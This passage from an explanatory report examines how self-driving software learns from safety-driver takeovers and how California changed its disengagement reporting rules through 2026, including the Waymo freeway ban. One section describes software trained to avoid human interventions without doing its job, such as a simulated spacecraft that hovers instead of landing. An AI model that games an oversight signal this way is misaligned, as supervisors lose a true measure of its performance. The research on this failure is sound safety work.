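Training should therefore rely more on the times when a cautious driver doesn't take over and the times when a relaxed driver does. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) partly does this by modelling how interventions come about, so that the system can learn about the software's action both when a person intervenes and when they don't. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method in simulation, on a real robot arm and in a study with human participants, and found that a handful of interventions could be enough to learn from. In a test car, such a model would also need data on whether the driver was watching, which a driver-facing camera could provide.

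Missed mistakes become more dangerous when developers train the software to avoid takeovers. Suppose two manoeuvres are equally dangerous, but drivers catch one 90% of the time and the other only 20%, perhaps because the hazard is in a blind spot. RLIF's average penalty is −0.9 for the first and −0.2 for the second, so training pushes the software towards the mistake that drivers usually miss. More takeover data from the same drivers would make this worse, because the software would learn the difference more precisely. Developers have to find the missed cases in other ways, such as through crashes, staged tests or reviewers who watch the recordings.

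When a safety driver doesn't take over, that still seems to be some evidence that the software is driving acceptably. In one variant of their method, Ren and colleagues let the scoring network replace recorded automated driving at any time, including when nobody was about to take over. In the six seconds before takeovers, the network replaced 78% of the recorded driving instead of 34%, and the software passed 79.4% of scenes instead of 81.4%. This is at most a hint that drivers' not intervening was a better guide than the network, because the gap is only 12 scenes and the variant also dropped the rule that a replacement must score clearly higher.

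### Cars that learn to do too little

Software can avoid takeovers without doing its job. Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated spacecraft that was supposed to land. A simulated supervisor stepped in whenever the spacecraft came down too fast near the ground. Software trained with RLIF to avoid these interventions kept the spacecraft away from the ground. A car that crawls through every junction, or waits indefinitely for a gap in traffic, could also avoid many takeovers.

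Needless takeovers strengthen this incentive. If a nervous driver interrupts 30% of normal passes around a cyclist but only 1% of waits behind one, the software will learn to wait, even if every pass was safe.

Pronovost and colleagues explain the problem by considering how many ways of driving would never cause a supervisor to intervene. If the supervisor intervenes at every departure from the best action, only the best way of driving qualifies. A huge number qualify if the supervisor intervenes only to stop one specific blunder, and most of them may be useless. They prove that no rule for choosing among the qualifying ways can be right for every task, so the choice has to use information from outside the interventions.

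Their solution is to keep the software close to what it could already do. It trains to maximise

−(expected interventions) − ω × (difference from the original software)

where ω is a small positive number. The original software already knew roughly how to land, so the spacecraft learned to land more gently instead of hovering. They also prove, under idealised assumptions, that this training can't increase the rate of interventions. But the original software has to contain useful knowledge of the task. When they started from software that had learned only to avoid interventions, it succeeded in nearly half of its attempts before the training and hardly improved.

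Developers of driving software use a cruder version of this safeguard by mixing takeovers with ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues varied the mix and got the best results when takeovers and the seconds before them made up 20% of the training samples. Performance declined as the share rose above that, and was worst when the software trained on nothing else, probably because it had no examples of ordinary driving to learn from.

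Takeovers can also teach a car to drive less cautiously. In Gao and colleagues' work, a program took over when the car was about to crash, and also when it was stuck in dense traffic and had missed its chances to change lanes. After training, the car ran out of time on 9.2% of routes, down from 12.4%, without the usual rule that makes a stationary car creep forward. In Waymo's pedestrian case, the safety driver accelerated past a person on the sidewalk, so copying the takeover would teach the car to slow down less for pedestrians. Schwager and colleagues' commuters often set their speed slightly above the legal limit, so a car that copied them would also speed.

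### Different thresholds, noise and disagreement

Some kinds of driver imperfection harm these methods more than others. Pronovost and colleagues simulated an expert who took over when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set threshold, and they varied that threshold. RLIF worked well when the threshold was low and poorly when it was high, while their own method improved on the original software across the range. In Luo and colleagues' theory, too, a higher threshold means the trained software may fall further short of the best possible.

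In simulation, a driver who takes over readily looks better for training than one who waits. The simulated expert had an exact value for each action, so lowering its threshold for taking over only added correct information. With real drivers, a lower threshold also brings more needless takeovers.

Pronovost and colleagues tested such errors separately by adding random needless interventions and randomly leaving out necessary ones. Their method still worked well with a lot of noise and consistently beat RLIF. But random errors are easier to handle because they average out over many drives. A driver who dislikes one kind of roundabout will take over there every time, and more data from that driver will contain the same error.

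Luo and colleagues had the expert step in at random moments, so that the timing carried no information. In the pen task, RLIF's average score fell from 78 to 35, below the 54 for plain imitation. The loss was smaller in two other tasks, probably because the expert's actions after stepping in were still useful. When Luo and colleagues made the expert a worse judge of when to step in, the trained software also performed worse.

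Disagreement between drivers is harder to study with a single simulated expert. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* notes that this family of methods works well only if people intervene consistently, so it uses their way of labelling interventions but not their way of training. Drivers who intervene more also contribute more data, so software trained on everyone's pooled takeovers will mostly learn the habits of the drivers who intervene most, who may be the most nervous ones. Giving each driver equal weight would help, as would having several people judge the same recordings.

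### Recording the reason

Many of these problems would be smaller if the log showed why the driver took over. Nvidia, which sells computers and software for self-driving cars, has used an application called IncidentUI to collect the reasons. Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang (2020) describe it in *Developing IncidentUIdroid*, a report on their student project, which moved the application to an Android tablet. After every disengagement, a survey appears in the test car for recording the reason and how comfortable the ride was, both front to back and side to side. Nvidia uses the answers to improve its software's perception of the road, use of maps, and planning.

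A second person in the car, the co-pilot, fills in the survey so the driver can keep watching the road. The new version also lets the co-pilot save an event's survey and complete it after the drive, which is safer and less rushed but relies more on memory.

The co-pilot can also press a green button when the car does something unexpected, even if the driver lets it continue. This records behaviour that someone disliked but that did not justify a takeover, which takeover records alone would miss. Mistakes that neither person noticed still go unrecorded.

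When each takeover is recorded with its reason, engineers can decide how to use it. They can leave out takeovers that were accidental or reflected only the driver's taste, report wrong speed limits to the people who maintain the map, and train the system on takeovers where it misjudged a pedestrian. This sorting could matter a lot, since most of the interventions that Schwager and colleagues studied came from personal preference. In Ren and colleagues' raw logs, 35.8% of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, and 22.3% concerned avoiding obstacles. A developer who wanted a safer car might give the obstacle takeovers more weight than their share of the log.

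Engineers also need to check the driver's actions. Liu and colleagues used a rule-based program as the driver and still had to discard some takeovers in which the program collided, left the route or got stuck. Human drivers probably make such errors too, and a survey that covers only the software's mistakes will not reveal them.

### Why biased data can still help

A cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, which makes their takeover rates useless for comparing two cars but matters much less for training. Suppose the software can brake for a pedestrian late, which is a failure, or in time, which may still scare the driver. Both drivers are much more likely to take over when it brakes late, so with either driver, training the software to avoid takeovers teaches it to brake in time.

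Training compares two actions in similar situations, whereas a ranking compares cars that different people supervised. If the same drivers judge both actions, their general level of caution largely cancels out. But more data will not remove biases that favour one action over the other, such as a nervous driver's tolerance for hesitation or a tendency to miss one kind of mistake.

A developer can also tolerate more mistakes than a regulator can. If bad labels make the software worse, tests on other scenes can reveal it before release, and the company has lost only some computing time. Ren and colleagues had such a test, so they could see that copying helped in some kinds of scene and not in others. The test has to check for hesitation as well as collisions, since a car that stops for everything would do well on a test that counted only collisions. The takeover rate can't serve as the test,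 because the training may have taught the software to avoid takeovers without making it safer.

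## Takeover counts as a regulatory metric

Developers can test the software on other scenes to find out whether they drew the wrong lesson from takeovers, but regulators have to rely mostly on what companies send them. In April 2025, California proposed requiring companies to report far more takeovers. That December, it proposed to stop collecting disengagement reports altogether, and under the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must report other events instead.

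### From more reports to none

Under the April 2025 draft, companies would have reported disengagements monthly instead of yearly. They would have had to include any disengagement where the test driver "determines it to be appropriate", as well as those where the system detected its own anomalous behaviour, was about to leave its operational design domain or brought the car to a safe stop. The main exemption was for disengagements the company expected because they were part of a planned test or happened at the geographic edge of the domain.

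Companies would also have had to report disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations". The California DMV said it wanted to see even takeovers that a company later judged unnecessary. It planned to use the reports to discuss problems and fixes with each company, and to assess applications to test without a driver. Both uses involve one company at a time, so they avoid many of the problems of ranking companies.

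The draft would have closed the two largest loopholes in the old rule: the vague word "requires" and the filtering by simulation. But it would also have made companies report a huge number of needless takeovers to the DMV. If Waymo's drivers had disengaged as often in California in 2025 as they did in Phoenix in 2019, the company would have reported about 16,000 takeovers over its 3.3 million test miles instead of 174. Its software has probably improved since 2019, so the real number might have been much lower, but the companies had reason to complain about the burden.

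The California DMV took written comments until June 2025 and held a hearing in San Francisco, which the industry, consumer advocates, and local transportation agencies attended. The department's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the December revision, reported that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reports. The department accepted the industry's recommendation to drop the reports, and its explanation of that decision mentions no comments from anyone else.

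The companies had argued that crash rates, compared with those of human drivers, measure safety more directly. That is a good argument for Waymo, which has driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, but a company that is still testing has driven too few miles to measure its crash rate well. Under the new rules, a company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can test a light vehicle without one. Even with no injury crashes in that distance, it could rule out only injury-crash rates above about 60 per million miles, or 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

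The companies also argued that disengagements, system failures and immobilised cars all capture "essentially the same scenario", in which the car reaches a safe stop. Many takeovers don't fit that description. When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian and then drives on, no failure has brought the car to a safe stop, and the system may not have detected any problem.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gave more weight to a different argument, that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons. This is true of takeovers in general, but it conflicts with the claim that the three measures overlap, because if most disengagements are routine, they can't be essentially the same events as system failures.

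### What companies report now

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the rules now in force. For cars in testing, companies have to report the following:

| Report | What counts | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-relevant system failure | The test driver took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably | With a safety driver |
| Immobilisation | The car stopped in traffic and needed human help to move | Driverless |
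| Hard braking | The system slowed the car by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Both |
| Miles travelled | Automated miles driven by each car | Both, listed separately |
| Crash | Any crash in California that the company must report to the federal government | Both |
| Police notice | An officer saw an alleged traffic violation while the car was driving itself | Both |

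Some of the new reporting is clearly better than the old annual filing. Most reports are monthly, and those on failures, immobilisations and hard braking include coordinates precise to about 11 metres. The rules keep the draft's ban on filtering by simulation, so a company can't leave out a system failure because its simulator predicts that nothing bad would have followed. The DMV can also ask for sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a failure and the steering and braking commands the system issued.

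Driverless cars began to get stuck in the street in 2021 and 2022, and companies did not have to tell the DMV about these stops. In the immobilisation report, they must now state how long the car was stuck, who moved it, whether it was on rail tracks, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. This requirement also gives companies a reason not to build cars that avoid trouble by staying still.

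Mileage remains a weak point because companies must separate driverless from supervised miles, but not freeway from city miles. An outsider can locate each failure on a map and still not know how many miles the cars drove on that kind of road. Hard-braking rates are also hard to interpret, since companies report hard braking only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, while the mileage covers every public road. A company that moved its tests to side streets with lower limits would report less hard braking per mile even if its software stayed the same.

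The April 2025 draft covered braking on all public roads. Its threshold was a deceleration of more than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) with a drop of 7 mph (about 3.1 m/s) in one second, and both figures barely changed after the draft. The DMV later excluded slower roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision at high speed, and because reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. But nearly half of the driverless Waymo crashes that the IIHS study counted happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

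The DMV based the original threshold on research about human drivers. One study it cited found that 0.47 g was the best cut-off for identifying problematic drivers. A person who brakes hard has often reacted late. A driving system may also brake hard because it detected something that wasn't there, or because it responded well to someone running a red light. The reports should help separate these cases, because companies must name the type of object that triggered the braking, and "no recognized object" is one of the options.

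It is too early to learn much from the new reports. The requirements to report failures, immobilisations, braking and mileage started 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the requirements started on 26 August 2026, and companies had at most three monthly failure reports to file by early December. The last annual disengagement reports ended with November 2025, so California seems to have no regular record of takeovers for the nearly nine months before the new requirements started.

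### Does "malfunction" include bad judgment?

In the earlier T-junction example, the car works as designed but fails to predict that a pedestrian will cross, so the safety driver has to take over. Whether the company has to report this takeover depends on what the DMV means by "malfunction".

On a narrow reading, it means something broke. This is the usual engineering sense, and it fits the DMV's explanation that the new rule focuses on system reliability and leaves out "conservative safety practices". The takeover would then go unreported. It would not appear in the hard-braking report either, because that covers only braking by the system, and there was no crash to report.

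There is also some support for a broader reading that covers misjudgements as well as broken parts. The definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and companies must choose a cause from a list that includes construction, weather and the actions of other road users. These would more naturally cause a misjudgement than a broken part. However, "degraded" doesn't quite fit a system that has always misread pedestrians at this kind of junction, because its driving hasn't got worse.

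Fu and colleagues found misjudgements five times as common as malfunctions, so a company that read the new rule broadly would report about six times as many of the same events as one that read it narrowly. The earlier filings give little reason to expect all companies to choose the same reading.

The ban on simulation filters is also less useful than it looks, because it applies only after a company has decided that an event was a system failure. A company that wants a low count can call the takeover precautionary, which takes even less work than running a simulation.

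The DMV justified replacing the old rule by saying that it covered routine takeovers, which an earlier section showed was wrong. That description fits the DMV's own proposed replacement, the April 2025 draft, much better. The DMV did not publicly consider keeping the old rule with a clearer definition.

The DMV could still settle the matter without rewriting the rules. Companies file their reports on a template that comes with a dictionary of terms. The DMV could add a sentence to that dictionary defining a failure to include any case in which the driver had to prevent a collision or a traffic violation, even if nothing broke.

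### The case for repeal

The best argument for repeal is that publishing takeover counts puts pressure on safety drivers to hesitate, as Chris Urmson of Aurora feared. In the earlier model, a company with the cautious driver has a strong incentive to encourage hesitation. Making its software flawless would cut its takeover rate by 8% if the number of scares stayed the same, while persuading the driver to behave like the relaxed one would cut it by 88% at almost no cost to the company. That change in behavior would expose the public to one more uncaught failure for every 63 takeovers removed from the count.

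The new rule removes much of this pressure. A precautionary takeover no longer adds to any published number, so the driver can intervene at the slightest doubt. Companies may still misclassify events afterwards, which makes the data worse but is less dangerous than a driver waiting too long to take over, which can get someone killed.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the published counts influenced drivers. Waymo encouraged takeovers and filtered them afterwards, which distorted the count but left drivers free to take over. The pressure to avoid takeovers may have been stronger at small companies that needed to show investors a low count, though this is speculation.

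Repeal also gives up less information than it once would have, because supervised testing has become a smaller part of automated driving and no takeover count can cover miles driven without a safety driver. According to the California State Assembly, 4.2 million of the more than 9 million test miles in the last reporting year were driverless. Waymo drove another 61.5 million miles in California under its deployment permit from 2023 on.

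People kept using takeover counts to rank companies, although the DMV said they were not meant for that. The department may reasonably have decided that no disclaimer would stop this.

### The case for a repaired count

Takeovers are still the main record of misjudgements that a human corrected before anyone got hurt. The other new reports don't replace that record, because crash reports arrive after the harm, immobilisation reports cover only cars that stopped, and police officers see a tiny fraction of what the cars do.

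In 2024 the California legislature passed AB 3061, a bill by San Francisco Assemblymember Matt Haney. It would have required companies to report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations from commercial service as well as testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

San Francisco's own complaints were mostly about driverless cars blocking streets and emergency crews. In 2023 the city's transport and fire officials were compiling their own lists of these incidents. The new immobilisation reports address much of that complaint, but they don't help a consumer group that wants to know how a company's cars behave before it removes the driver.

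Groups like Consumer Watchdog value takeover counts because they can reveal changes that the groups might otherwise miss. Consumer Watchdog noticed a real change in Nuro's last filing, but without the routes, the drivers' instructions or the individual events, it could not tell whether the software had become worse.

The DMV could keep the information and reduce the pressure on drivers by requiring companies to report every takeover but publishing only those that a review had found necessary. The rules already let companies file a redacted version of their data to protect business secrets. However, the public would have to trust the DMV's review, which is harder because the department has described its own old rule inaccurately.

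### How other regulators approach it

The federal government requires companies to report certain crashes but not takeovers. The requirement comes from a 2021 standing order, which sets reporting deadlines based on a crash's severity. The order is not part of the permanent federal regulations, so the government could withdraw it fairly easily. California has prepared for this by writing the order's June 2025 version into its own rules, which will still apply if the federal order ends. California also collects test mileage, which the federal order does not require, so an outsider may be able to calculate crash rates for test fleets in the state.

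Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, and makes it a crime for companies to withhold certain safety information or give false information. Judging vehicles against this standard makes it harder to dismiss a misjudgement just because nothing in the car was broken. But the standard applies to vehicles that are already authorised, and Olleja and colleagues' tests of two official driver models show how hard it is to turn "careful and competent" into a calculation.

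China's national rules for road tests, which three ministries issued in 2021, require test cars to store data from at least 90 seconds before an accident or a failure. California requires cars to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and companies to keep it for three years. The state's DMV can request similar data about a system failure, but its reporting rule for failures does not require companies to keep the recordings, so a company that deletes its takeover recordings after a month may have nothing to send.

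All three approaches avoid the main fault of California's old count, which was that it combined very different events into one number. However, the public cannot learn from any of them what safety drivers had to correct.

### What persuaded the DMV to ban Waymo from freeways

In November 2026 the DMV took its strongest action so far under the new rules, banning Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways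 After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

The DMV acted on a few well-described events and their history. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in May. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It later resumed freeway service, and the cars drove into a closure again. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" that continued despite corrective actions.

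Waymo pointed out that the incident on Route 101 involved no collision or injury. Waymo's overall crash record is very good. Neither fact resolves the DMV's concern, because the rules define an imminent hazard by the likelihood of a severe injury if the cars keep driving while the department investigates. A car that enters a closed lane may meet workers on foot, and a good average over tens of millions of miles is weak evidence of how it will behave there.

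The new reports might not have revealed this problem, because the cars did not crash and may never have braked hard or become stuck. The system-failure report applies only to cars with a driver. A police notice could have recorded either incident if an officer had written one. The DMV can also act on credible reports from other agencies, the public or social media, and it had a widely shared video of the freeway incident. But when a driverless car enters an empty work zone at three in the morning, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs.

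The ban also shows why evidence about particular situations has become more useful to the DMV. The 2026 rules explicitly allow the department to restrict a company by area, type of road, weather or hours, or to require a safety driver under certain conditions. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the whole service stopped. A regulator that can bar a company from freeways alone needs to know how the company's cars drive there, and any statewide rate is too coarse for that.

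Takeovers could help the DMV decide when to lift the ban. The agency first wants proof that the driverless system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Each time one of those cars approaches a closure, either the software handles it or the specialist takes over.

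The right denominator is the number of closures. If the software handled 300 without needing help, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than 1% of such closures. But a specialist who knows about the ban will probably take over early. If that happened at 30 of the 300 closures, nobody would know what the software would have done at those 30. Waymo would have to replay those cases, or stage closures on a test track where the specialist can safely wait longer.

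The reporting rule does not guarantee that the DMV will see these takeovers. If Waymo decides that a car heading for a row of cones misjudged the scene but did not malfunction, it may leave the event out of its monthly report. The DMV would then have to ask for the recordings, which the rules allow.

### What a usable takeover report would contain

A better report would let readers tell necessary takeovers from needless ones and estimate how many necessary ones the drivers missed. Most of the information for this already exists in some company's logs or can be produced with the methods that earlier sections described.

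| What the company files | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A recording from 30 seconds before the takeover, with the path the software was planning | What the system was about to do |
| The driver's reason, recorded soon afterwards | Whether the driver feared a collision, was being polite or pressed a pedal by accident |
| Separate verdicts from several reviewers, who watch a clip that stops before the driver acts | Whether competent people would accept the system's driving |
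| A replay with many possible reactions by other road users | How likely a collision or a near miss was |
| Miles by type of road, and encounters with situations such as closures | How many chances the system had to fail |
| The software version and a code for the driver | Whether a change came from the car or from the person |
| Records of the driver's attention, and results from staged failures | What share of failures the drivers catch |

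Filing all of this for every takeover would be too much work. A company could send the recording, the version and the driver's reason automatically, and use a quick replay to pick out cases for human review. It would need a cautious cut-off, because selecting only the cases where the replay shows contact would leave out many near misses.

The regulator would then have to check the takeovers that the company had dismissed, and a small sample would not be enough. Suppose a company dismisses 16,000 takeovers in a year, and an auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. Up to 1% of the dismissals, or 160, could still be wrong, which is nearly as many takeovers as Waymo reported for all of 2025. If the auditor checked 3,000 and found no mistakes, that limit would fall to about 16. At five minutes per clip, checking 3,000 would take 250 hours, which a state agency could manage.

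Such a report would be most useful when a company asks to remove the safety driver. Suppose the relaxed driver from the model supervises the required 50,000 miles and makes 20 necessary takeovers, and staged tests show that this driver catches at least 80% of failures. The best estimate is then one failure every 2,000 miles. Allowing for chance, the number of failures could be as high as 39, or one every 1,300 miles. Either rate would be a good reason to refuse the request, even if the car had never crashed.

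The same evidence is a much weaker reason to approve. Even if the driver had made no necessary takeovers in 50,000 miles, the car could still fail about once every 13,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. Most failures would not injure anyone, so the car might well be safe enough. But the company would need other evidence to show that, such as more miles, staged tests of rare dangers and a gradual rollout that starts with few cars.

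A regulator could also use these reports to check whether a fix has worked, as on the freeways, and to decide which problems to raise with a company. It should not use them to set a maximum takeover rate, because the easiest way to stay below it would be for drivers to intervene less. It also should not publish a yearly table of totals, but it could publish the reviewed takeovers behind each decision to grant, refuse or restrict a permit, with the reviewers' verdicts and the number of times the car had faced the same situation.
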